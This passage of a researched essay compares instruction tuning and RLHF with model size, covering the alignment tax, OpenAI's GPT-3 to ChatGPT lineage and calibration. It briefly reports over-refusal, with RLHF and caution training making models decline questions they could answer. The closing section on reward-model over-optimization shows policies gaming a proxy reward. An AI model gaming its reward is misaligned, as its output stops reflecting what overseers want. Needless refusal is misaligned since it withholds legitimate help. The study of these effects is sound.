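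HELM gave every model examples, so the 52B model didn't win only because its rivals misunderstood the task. This makes HELM stronger evidence than the zero-shot wins over GPT-3. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning brings a broad set of advantages, but apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, they tested only two tuned models. Those two also differed from the rest in pretraining, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it built text-davinci-002. HELM included no large model in both tuned and untuned versions of the same size, so it can't show how much of the 52B model's rank came from tuning. It also didn't compare 52B and 530B models with the same tuning.

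### The same instruction tuning at several sizes

Wei and colleagues gave identical instruction tuning to models of 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters, then tested them on kinds of tasks that the tuning had not included. The 68B and 137B models improved substantially, but the three smaller models got worse.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggests that a small network uses up its capacity learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks and has less left for new ones, while a large network has room to learn both the tasks and the general skill of following instructions. The paper did not test this directly. If it is right, instruction tuning is closer to a complement to size than a substitute for it, because only large models benefit from it on new tasks.

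Sanh and colleagues' method improved a model of only 3B parameters, well below the size at which FLAN's tuning did harm. They suggest two reasons. Their base model, T5, was pretrained mostly to fill in missing words, which they consider a more effective preparation than predicting the next token. Their instructions were also more varied, and included one in which a Quora administrator asks whether two questions can be merged. Tuning therefore doesn't harm all small models. The effect depends on the base model and the tuning data, both of which developers control.

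"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" also compared T0 with FLAN, an instruction-tuned model twelve times its size. T0 did better on two datasets, about as well on two and worse on two. This is the best evidence here that a small tuned model can keep up with a large tuned one. A later version, T0++, did better still against FLAN, but its training mixture included some of the datasets in the comparison, such as COPA, so the original T0 gives the fairer comparison.

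Even so, T0 and FLAN had different architectures, pretraining and instructions. The tie shows that better choices in these areas can make up for a twelvefold difference in size on some classification tasks, but the larger model might also gain from the same choices.

### The alignment tax

RLHF can also lower benchmark scores. Researchers call this loss the "alignment tax" because it comes from training a model to behave as people want. OpenAI saw it when training GPT-3 with PPO alone. These are the 175B model's scores on the three tests where the loss was the biggest problem.

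| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | None | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Several | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | None | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Several | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | None | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation | Several | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The losses under PPO alone are large. On SQuADv2, the 175B model scored below the untuned 1.3B GPT-3, despite being more than a hundred times larger.

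The InstructGPT column shows the remedy, PPO with pretraining text mixed in, which OpenAI calls PPO-ptx. The quantity to maximize becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward with its KL penalty, as before. The added term is the log-probability of pretraining text, so the objective falls if the model gets worse at predicting such text. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and the researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

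PPO-ptx removed only part of the alignment tax. With examples in the prompt, it eliminated the loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on DROP, but translation stayed about three points below GPT-3. Without examples, all three scores remained below GPT-3's, and DROP barely recovered.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to where it started, didn't fully restore the scores. The researchers tried this on the 1.3B model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference and raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, and the reward dropped sharply. The scores probably didn't fully recover because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly protect translation, which few customers may have asked for.

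Some of the alignment tax may also come from answer format. On the DROP question of which age group had the second most people, the expected answer is "25 to 44". A full sentence containing that phrase would get a lower overlap score, even though a customer might like it better. This would explain why examples of short answers in the prompt raised DROP scores so much, and why supervised fine-tuning alone, before any reinforcement learning, had already cut the 175B model's zero-shot score to 15.8.

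### Whether larger models pay less

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that RLHF's effect on benchmark scores depends on model size. They trained Anthropic models of many sizes with RLHF and tested them on multiple-choice exams, commonsense questions, trivia and story completion. Small models got worse, in some cases severely. Without examples in the prompt, the 13B and 52B models improved on everything except trivia, which the researchers call an "alignment bonus". With examples, these large models did about as well as before.

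RLHF also lowered the programming scores of small coding models and raised those of large ones, although the human feedback contained very little code. The gains were modest, and adding a few code examples to the untuned 52B model's prompt helped slightly more than RLHF did. RLHF seems to have made the model better at using programming ability it already had.

These comparisons apply the same tuning to models of different sizes. They are evidence against the idea that tuning can replace size, because training that lowers a small model's scores and raises a large one's widens the gap between them. Bai and colleagues mention two reasons for caution. They had collected the human feedback using 52B models, so the data may have suited large models better. They also listed the options in multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

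Greater size evidently didn't protect GPT-3 from the alignment tax in OpenAI's tests. With PPO alone and examples in the prompt, the 175B model lost more than the 1.3B model on the three tests where scores fell most. It lost 17.8 points against 10.8 on SQuADv2, 13.4 against 9.7 on translation, and 7.5 against 3.8 on DROP. The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement with Anthropic's results, since Anthropic's tests relied less on free-form answers scored by overlap with a reference. It can't explain all of it, because both companies used HellaSwag. Anthropic's large models improved on that test with no pretraining text mixed into their tuning, while OpenAI's 175B model got worse until the researchers added some.

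*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) measured the alignment tax on models trained with hand-designed rewards instead of a learned reward model. The best design scored answers differently for different types of question and included a measure of relevance. Removing any of its components increased the tax. Developers can therefore lower the tax by designing a better reward, as well as by choosing a larger model or adding pretraining text.

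### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

The most thorough before-and-after test of RLHF from this period used a single large model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the GPT-4 base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, using prompts that included worked answers to similar questions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

Scores on individual exams moved much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. But these exams were short, so the changes amount to eight questions out of 60 in chemistry and four out of 30 in economics. RLHF raised the score on 13 exams and lowered it on 15. Weighting each exam by its number of questions gives almost the same result, with the RLHF model answering about eight fewer questions correctly out of more than 3,300.

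OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. The evidence supports this only for multiple-choice questions. OpenAI didn't compare the base and RLHF models on written answers because its essay prompts favored a model that follows instructions. RLHF did make a big difference on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the RLHF version was far better. A model trained to imitate web text is likely to repeat the misconceptions that the test targets.

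The same report compares instruction-tuned models with a stronger base model on MMLU. The best result from outside OpenAI was 75.2%, from Flan-PaLM, a 2022 Google model that applied FLAN-style tuning to the much larger PaLM. The best outside model without such tuning scored 70.7%. The GPT-4 base model, with examples in the prompt and no RLHF, scored 86.4%. An untuned model therefore beat a well-tuned one by 11 points because its pretraining was better, but OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

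RLHF clearly worsened GPT-4's calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the questions where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other confidence levels. On part of MMLU, the base model was very close to perfect calibration, while the post-trained model was significantly worse.

The mathematics of RLHF makes this unsurprising. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. RLHF pays for reward, and the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

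$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the reward model scores A higher by just 0.1. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, training to the optimum would multiply the ratio of A to B by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and raise the probability of A to 99.6%. The model would still choose the same answer, so its accuracy wouldn't change, but its confidence would be far too high. Real training stops short of this optimum but shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

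Users can recover some of the lost information by asking the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers with the confidence it stated in words. The stated confidence was substantially better calibrated, even after a standard correction to the probabilities. This matters to anyone hoping to save money with a small model, because a common plan is to send a question to a larger model only when the small one is unsure, and that works only if the small model's confidence reliably indicates whether its answer is right.

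### Why test scores and preferences disagree

FLAN and T0 did well on benchmarks, but when OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on the same data, its labelers preferred the FLAN version to the company's own supervised model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 version 26.8%. All three were built on the same base model, so size doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers point to the lack of variety in these collections' inputs as well as the scarcity of open-ended tasks. A public dataset may contain thousands of items, but they are all versions of one task, even when the instruction is reworded. More training of this kind probably wouldn't have helped, because the FLAN version's score from the reward model stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

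By contrast, supervised tuning on demonstrations lowered the 175B model's HellaSwag score from 79.1 to 74.1 and its translation score from 39.9 to 35.1 when the prompt included examples. Labelers still preferred the tuned model's answers to plain GPT-3's by a wide margin. Each kind of tuning improved performance on tasks like those in its training data and sometimes worsened it on others.

A small model may thus beat a large one on a benchmark because its tuning data resembles the benchmark. The result is still useful to a developer whose own task is similar, such as sorting reviews or checking whether a claim follows from a document. That developer could use T0 instead of GPT-3, at one sixteenth the size. A developer who needs a general assistant has much less reason to expect the result to carry over, and would need to test both models on real user requests.

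## From GPT-3 to InstructGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the best-known case of a tuned model succeeding with real users. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and by January 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate quoted in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. OpenAI had replaced the base model since GPT-3, a 2020 model used mostly by programmers, but for months hardly anyone outside the company knew. ChatGPT's success is therefore weaker evidence for what tuning can do to an old model than it would be if OpenAI had simply applied RLHF to GPT-3, as is usually told.

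### The released models

Before ChatGPT, people used OpenAI's language models mainly through its API, a paid service that lets a program send text to a model and get text back. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was named "davinci" on the API. Later names added a purpose and a version number. The models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 have different base models, although their names misleadingly suggest that the second is a revision of the first.

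| Model | First available | Base | Base changed from the row above? | Tuning | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | GPT-3 | – | None | 175 billion |
| davinci-instruct-beta | By early 2021 | GPT-3 | No | SFT | Presumably 175 billion |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | No | FeedME | Presumably 175 billion |
| code-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | None | Undisclosed |
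| text-davinci-002 | By mid-2022 | code-davinci-002 | No | FeedME | Undisclosed |
| text-davinci-003 | November 28, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Probably not | PPO | Undisclosed |
| ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Probably not | PPO, with dialogue data | Undisclosed |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Unknown | Tuned for chat, details undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Most of this account of the lineage comes from a model index for researchers that OpenAI published in late November 2022 and later extended. cfanz.cn reproduces it in Chinese. The dates for the two 002 models are approximate. *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022), published eleven days after ChatGPT came out, puts the start of code-davinci-002's beta test between April and July and the release of text-davinci-002 in May or June.

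Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing parameters and doesn't normally add new ones, so the two tuned versions of GPT-3 presumably have 175 billion parameters. The GPT-3.5 models have no published parameter count, so the same inference can't be made for them.

The two "probably not" entries need some explanation. The index describes text-davinci-003 only as an improvement on text-davinci-002. According to the index, OpenAI also generally used the best data available at the time, so two models trained by the same method may have learned from different data. Fu and colleagues treat text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT as tuned versions of code-davinci-002, which is the natural reading, but OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT names only the GPT-3.5 series.

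AIwire (2022) was more specific than OpenAI, reporting that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003, which had been released two days before it. But in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led ChatGPT's development, described a separate instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning and released "a little before ChatGPT". The timing fits text-davinci-003, so the two models were more likely developed from a common base than one from the other.

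### FeedME

The index lists three kinds of tuning. SFT and PPO are the methods from the InstructGPT experiment. FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote and on answers from OpenAI's models that labelers rated 7 for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 7.

A little algebra shows how this differs from PPO. Suppose a single model $\pi^{\text{old}}$ wrote all the samples. Keeping only those with a top rating gives a training set in which answers to a prompt $x$ have the distribution

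$$\pi^{\text{FeedME}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, P(7 \mid x, y)$$

where $P(7 \mid x,y)$ is the chance that a labeler gives answer $y$ a 7. If answers A and B were equally common, and labelers gave A a 7 in 60% of cases and B in 30%, then A would be twice as common as B after filtering. PPO can go much further. In the previous section's example, training to the optimum multiplied the ratio by about 148.

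The filter also discards information. It removes answers that score 6 along with answers that score 1, so training doesn't distinguish the nearly right answer from the terrible one. PPO uses the whole range of scores, and it can lower the probability of answers the model currently tends to generate.

FeedME may still be influenced by RLHF. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jan Leike said the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. Leike didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were trained with PPO, a FeedME model would have learned to copy answers that PPO had shaped.

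The index therefore shows that, contrary to a common belief, the InstructGPT models OpenAI first offered as its API default were not trained with the method in the published experiment. OpenAI made them the default in January 2022, when it announced that people preferred the small tuned model to GPT-3. The experiment used PPO, but a side note to the announcement said the API models used a "similar but slightly different training method", which turned out to be FeedME. Customers don't appear to have had a model identified as PPO until text-davinci-003, ten months after the announcement. On ChatGPT's launch day, VentureBeat (2022) quoted the data company Scale, which described text-davinci-003 as a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002.

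### The hidden change of base

The more important correction is that the largest known difference between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 was the base model. Both had FeedME tuning. The name GPT-3.5 was not public until the index appeared, and *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5* (2022) called it "previously-unannounced", so anyone who compared the two models before then would have assumed that OpenAI had improved its tuning of GPT-3.

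OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021", according to the index's wording, preserved in Scrapbox's *GPT-3.5*. Fu and colleagues date most of GPT-3's web text to between 2016 and 2019, so the new base model had about two more years of text and much more code.

They also found a technical reason to think that code-davinci-002 was not simply GPT-3 with extra training. GPT-3 can process 2,048 tokens at a time, and code-davinci-002 about 8,000. GPT models represent each position in the text with its own set of learned numbers, and GPT-3 has none for positions beyond 2,048 because it was never trained on longer sequences. Stretching such a model beyond its trained length usually damages its performance, so a new pretraining run is the simpler explanation.

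The LessWrong post shows how far the wrong assumptions had spread. Its author had earlier published a widely read essay about "mode collapse" in text-davinci-002, its tendency to give nearly the same answer every time where a base model would give many different ones. The essay's observations held up, but its title wrongly attributed the behavior to RLHF. The author discussed the results with dozens of people over several months, and nobody pointed out that text-davinci-002 wasn't an RLHF model.

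The new base also affects how to interpret the HELM results in the previous section, where text-davinci-002 came first. The model was pretrained on newer data and more code than GPT-3, so instruction tuning may not explain all of its lead.

The InstructGPT of January 2022 was a tuned GPT-3, according to the index, but *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review interview with four OpenAI employees, describes it as a tuned version of GPT-3.5. Liam Fedus, one of the four, told Heaven that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model. This is right if Fedus meant the later InstructGPT models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but not if he meant the one in the 2022 experiment. A reader who assumes he meant the 2022 model will wrongly conclude that only the tuning changed between the preference test and ChatGPT.

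### What benchmarks show along the line

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) tested six of these models on 21 datasets covering nine types of language-understanding task, with and without examples in the prompt. The models were davinci and text-davinci-001 from the GPT-3 series, and code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo from the GPT-3.5 series.

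Scores did not rise steadily from one release to the next. Text-davinci-003 scored about the same as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, and code-davinci-002 often beat the models OpenAI had tuned from it. The researchers concluded that RLHF makes a model's answers more like a person's but makes the model somewhat worse at these tasks.

The similar scores of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are the more informative result about RLHF. If the two models share a base, as seems likely, the comparison roughly isolates the effect of replacing FeedME with PPO, which was very small on these tests. The strength of code-davinci-002 is another case of the alignment tax. Fu and colleagues had already noticed that many papers got their best benchmark results from code-davinci-002, and they thought it was probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for ordinary language, despite its name.

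Both findings need wide margins of error, because Ye and colleagues used 100 examples per dataset for some models and the full dataset for others. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 random examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100}$, or 4 percentage points, so it could easily fall between 72% and 88%. A five-point difference on one dataset is therefore weak evidence when one of the scores comes from such a sample. The finding of "about level on most tasks" is more reliable because it describes a pattern across many datasets.

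The tasks also favor the base model, because most have short, fixed answers, such as the sentiment of a review or the names in a sentence, and very few requests to ChatGPT are of this kind.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with "the same methods as InstructGPT" but different data. Human trainers first wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could look at a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with the new conversations. It then used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning of a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022.

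To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. This is the InstructGPT comparison step with a conversation in place of a single prompt. OpenAI then fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

Repeated rounds of training may have mattered as much as the dialogue. Schulman told Patel that one round of fine-tuning on human-written answers would not have been enough to reproduce ChatGPT, however good the answers. It is hard to train a model to fit text that it would not have produced itself. Repeatedly training it on its own answers, after people have edited or ranked them, keeps the training data closer to what the model can do.

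OpenAI illustrated the change with a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. Both models are tuned, so the better answer didn't come simply from tuning an untuned model. But OpenAI chose the example and didn't identify in the post which InstructGPT model wrote the first answer.

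OpenAI acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer. And supervised training can teach a model to answer confidently without the necessary information, because the right answer depends on what information the model has, while the demonstration reflects what the human knows. If a trainer writes down the population of a small town and the model has no record of it, the model learns to state populations confidently whether or not it has them.

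ChatGPT was also wordy. OpenAI traced this partly to trainers who preferred long answers that looked thorough, the same bias that appeared in the Reddit summaries two years before. The model could also claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded. This last fault matters for the comparison with size because it means tuning had still not brought out everything the model could do.

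OpenAI's post on ChatGPT gives no parameter count, no amount of dialogue data, and no score or win rate for ChatGPT against GPT-3, the untuned GPT-3.5 base or a smaller model with the same tuning. Without these figures, the post can't settle whether tuning can replace a larger model.

### Fu, Peng and Khot's attribution

Fu and colleagues tried to work out from public evidence which stage of training produced which ability. They credit pretraining with fluent writing, world knowledge and the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. They think GPT-3's 175 billion parameters mostly store knowledge, and cite HELM's finding that scores on knowledge-heavy tasks rise with model size. Instruction tuning, in their view, taught the models to follow instructions and handle new kinds of task. Training on code probably gave the models their ability to reason step by step. RLHF made the answers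 longer and more balanced, and led the models to refuse more requests.

An appendix grades some of these claims by how strongly the evidence supports them, which is unusual and very useful.

| Claim | Their own grading | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on many kinds of instruction lets models handle new tasks | Conclusion | At least four papers |
| Tuning unlocks abilities that the base already has | Strong hypothesis | Tuning uses far less data than pretraining |
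| Training on code produced complex reasoning | Hypothesis | Models trained on code reason better |
| GPT-3.5 has a larger base than GPT-3 | Educated guess | Indirect signs only |

The claim about code matters most here because it attributes part of ChatGPT's ability to pretraining instead of tuning. Chain-of-thought prompting means having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. GPT-3 gained little from it. Text-davinci-001, which had instruction tuning, was also poor at it, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to be enough. Code-davinci-002 and its descendants did it well, as did Google's PaLM, which had some code in its training data. Fu and colleagues suggest that code helps because programs solve problems one step at a time. Code also often refers back to something defined much earlier, so predicting it may teach a model to keep track of long-range dependencies.

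The code model code-cushman-001, which has 12 billion parameters, sometimes reasoned better than text-davinci-001, an instruction-tuned model presumably more than fourteen times its size. If the difference came from training on code, then training data allowed a small model to outperform a much larger one without RLHF.

But code-davinci-002 differed from text-davinci-001 in more than code. It also had more recent text and a longer context, and it may have had more parameters. Fu and colleagues say they have correlations but no hard proof. They proposed a cleaner test comparing code-cushman-001 with T5 and an instruction-tuned T5, all of 11 or 12 billion parameters. In 2024, Schulman still knew of no public experiment on code and reasoning. He told Patel that such questions are hard to study because nobody can afford to pretrain many large models just to vary the data.

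Their case for "unlocking" is that fine-tuning is small compared with pretraining. The InstructGPT experiment used about 77,000 prompts in all, against 300 billion tokens for pretraining GPT-3, and instruction tuning for Flan-PaLM took 0.4% as much compute as its pretraining. Such small amounts of training can hardly have taught the models most of what they know, but they may still have taught something new, since a small amount of data can teach a narrow skill.

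Their account of ChatGPT is the weakest part, as they acknowledge. ChatGPT had no API at the time, so it was hard to benchmark, and they compared it with text-davinci-003 using what researchers had noticed while using the two models. They found ChatGPT wordier and better at declining questions about events after its training data ended, and both impressions have held up reasonably well. The second surprised them, because RLHF was meant to make answers more acceptable to people, not to teach a model the limits of its knowledge. They also thought ChatGPT had lost some ability to learn from examples in the prompt in exchange for keeping track of a conversation.

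### Why ChatGPT succeeded

The ChatGPT that the public used in 2023 differed from the GPT-3 that programmers used in 2020 in at least four ways. It had RLHF, a base model trained on newer text and more code, a conversational format, and a free website. The releases in between let us judge the effects of some of these differences separately.

RLHF is the usual explanation for ChatGPT's success. Lambert credits it with making ChatGPT's answers direct, conversational and concise, and with making a product that people could use every day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar account in March 2023. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he picks ChatGPT as the model that history may remember and adds, "It wasn't the underlying model that mattered." He says its usability mattered, and attributes that to both RLHF and the interface.

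RLHF may have been necessary for ChatGPT's success, but it wasn't sufficient. Text-davinci-003 had a GPT-3.5 base and PPO training, and OpenAI released it two days before ChatGPT, yet it remained a tool for developers. Schulman thought that adding a chat interface to the earlier reinforcement-learning model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry, but worse at facts and at recognizing what it didn't know.

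GPT-3.5 deserves more credit for ChatGPT than Altman's remark suggests. Schulman's team began building the chat assistant on it early in 2022 and soon noticed how good it was at helping with code. They also gave it a web browser, but played that feature down because the model's internal knowledge was already so good. Its coding ability and knowledge both came largely from pretraining. When Patel asked whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, Schulman said someone could have come fairly close with several rounds of training, assuming GPT-3.5 was available to fine-tune, but nobody at OpenAI has said the same of the original GPT-3.

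However, the base model can't explain why the public reaction to ChatGPT came in December 2022. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. Schulman agreed that the models didn't differ much on standard benchmarks, which fits what Ye and colleagues later measured. Developers had access to most of this ability for months without anything like the same public reaction.

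That leaves the dialogue format and free access. Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have a big positive effect. Schulman told Patel this might be because the older instruction models had a vague task, completing a text "in a nice or helpful way", which confused the people labeling the data as much as the model. People have a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so their examples and rankings were more consistent and the resulting model had a more coherent personality. If he is right, the dialogue format made RLHF work better, so the two are not competing explanations.

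A conversation also lets users say when a reply is too long or misses the point and ask for another, so the model doesn't have to be right the first time. Schulman told Heaven that users could get what they wanted "by going back and forth". A larger model might need fewer attempts, but for many everyday requests a second attempt takes almost no effort.

Free access may have mattered more to ChatGPT's popularity than the dialogue format, RLHF or the new base model. OpenAI had tried a chat model with all three on 30 or 40 friends and relatives. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that they liked it, but no one really raved about it. He suspected that ChatGPT spread partly because people showed one another what to do with it. Neither a test with a few dozen people nor a paid service for programmers can produce that effect.

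There is no way to measure how much each of the two contributed, because OpenAI introduced them to the public on the same day. Three months later, Leike said the team didn't understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity. These are recollections by people who built the product, some of them specialists in reinforcement learning, and none of them ran an experiment on the question. Schulman's account is somewhat more credible because he led the reinforcement-learning team and still gave so much credit to ease of use and the base model.

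### Did ChatGPT show that size was unnecessary?

The popular version of the claim goes well beyond what OpenAI's staff said. Altman's remark comes closest, but it was about why ChatGPT made history. A model can owe most of its ability to its size even if improving it further would not have changed how it was received.

ChatGPT's success can't show that a small model replaced a large one, because there is no evidence that ChatGPT was small. Its base came from an undisclosed model that Fu and colleagues guessed was larger than GPT-3. They said it might have used a mixture-of-experts design, which could have made it much larger. Their guess may be wrong, but the popular claim is true only if the base model was smaller than GPT-3.

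The comparison people made between ChatGPT and GPT-3 was also unfair to GPT-3, because it set a tuned model with 2021 data against an untuned one with 2019 data. Even a much smaller ChatGPT would have won partly because of its pretraining. Testing the claim would require giving a small and a large model the same dialogue training, and OpenAI never published such a comparison for ChatGPT.

OpenAI's situation in late 2022 suggests that tuning and a stronger base model each did something the other couldn't. GPT-4 had finished training in August, and according to Schulman the first versions, tuned with the older instruction data, were sometimes amazing but too unreliable to release. They made things up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged" text. GPT-3.5 with chat training was weaker, but it was easier to use and handled its limits more sensibly. Still, Schulman told Manke that nobody at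 OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT, because a much smarter model already existed. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that the team even considered holding ChatGPT back until it could run on GPT-4.

A better case for the popular claim might come from gpt-3.5-turbo, the version that OpenAI began selling through its API in March 2023. It cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, so many people concluded that OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to a much smaller network. Later that year, a paper by Microsoft researchers listed the model at 20 billion parameters. They then withdrew the paper, explaining that the number came from a Forbes article and that they had no direct knowledge of it. OpenAI has not confirmed the number.

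The price cut is evidence that the model became cheaper to run, but a smaller network is only one way to achieve that. A developer can also store the parameters at lower precision, process more requests at once, or use a mixture-of-experts design. If the 20-billion-parameter figure were right, gpt-3.5-turbo would be an impressive example of a small model replacing a large one, though both would have been extensively tuned. To credit RLHF, one would still need to know how OpenAI pretrained the smaller model and whether it had learned from a larger model's answers.

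## How far training on human approval can be pushed

If RLHF could replace model size, a developer could keep improving a model of fixed size by doing more RLHF. That might mean training longer against the same reward model, or using a larger reward model, more comparisons or more prompts. All of these have shown diminishing returns in experiments, and training against one reward model for too long makes the answers worse.

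### Over-optimization

Training against a reward model favors answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. Researchers call this over-optimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Finding the point where answers start to get worse would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6B reward model in place of human raters, treating its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

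They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. In the other, best-of-n, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's parameters don't change. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gain in gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

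$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much real quality the proxy can detect, and $\beta$ reflects how inaccurately it scores answers unlike those it was trained on. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Past the peak, more optimization lowers the gold reward. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

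Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for the gold reward. The proxy's own score bends much less, so we can use the same curve for it with a $\beta$ of 0.05. These values are invented, but Gao and colleagues found curves of this shape.

| Answers sampled, $n$ | $d$ | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
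| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

As the number of samples grows from 148 to 60,000, the measured reward rises by almost half, but the true reward falls by a third. By the true reward, the top-scoring answer out of 60,000 is hardly better than the top-scoring answer out of four.

In one example from the experiment, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, so the gold model isn't perfect either.

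Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.20 moves the peak from 148 samples to about 1,400 and raises the gold reward there from 1.00 to 1.25. But $\beta$ fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying the proxy's parameter count again.

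More comparisons also helped, once there were enough of them. With 2,000, the proxies' average loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty didn't raise the peak. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

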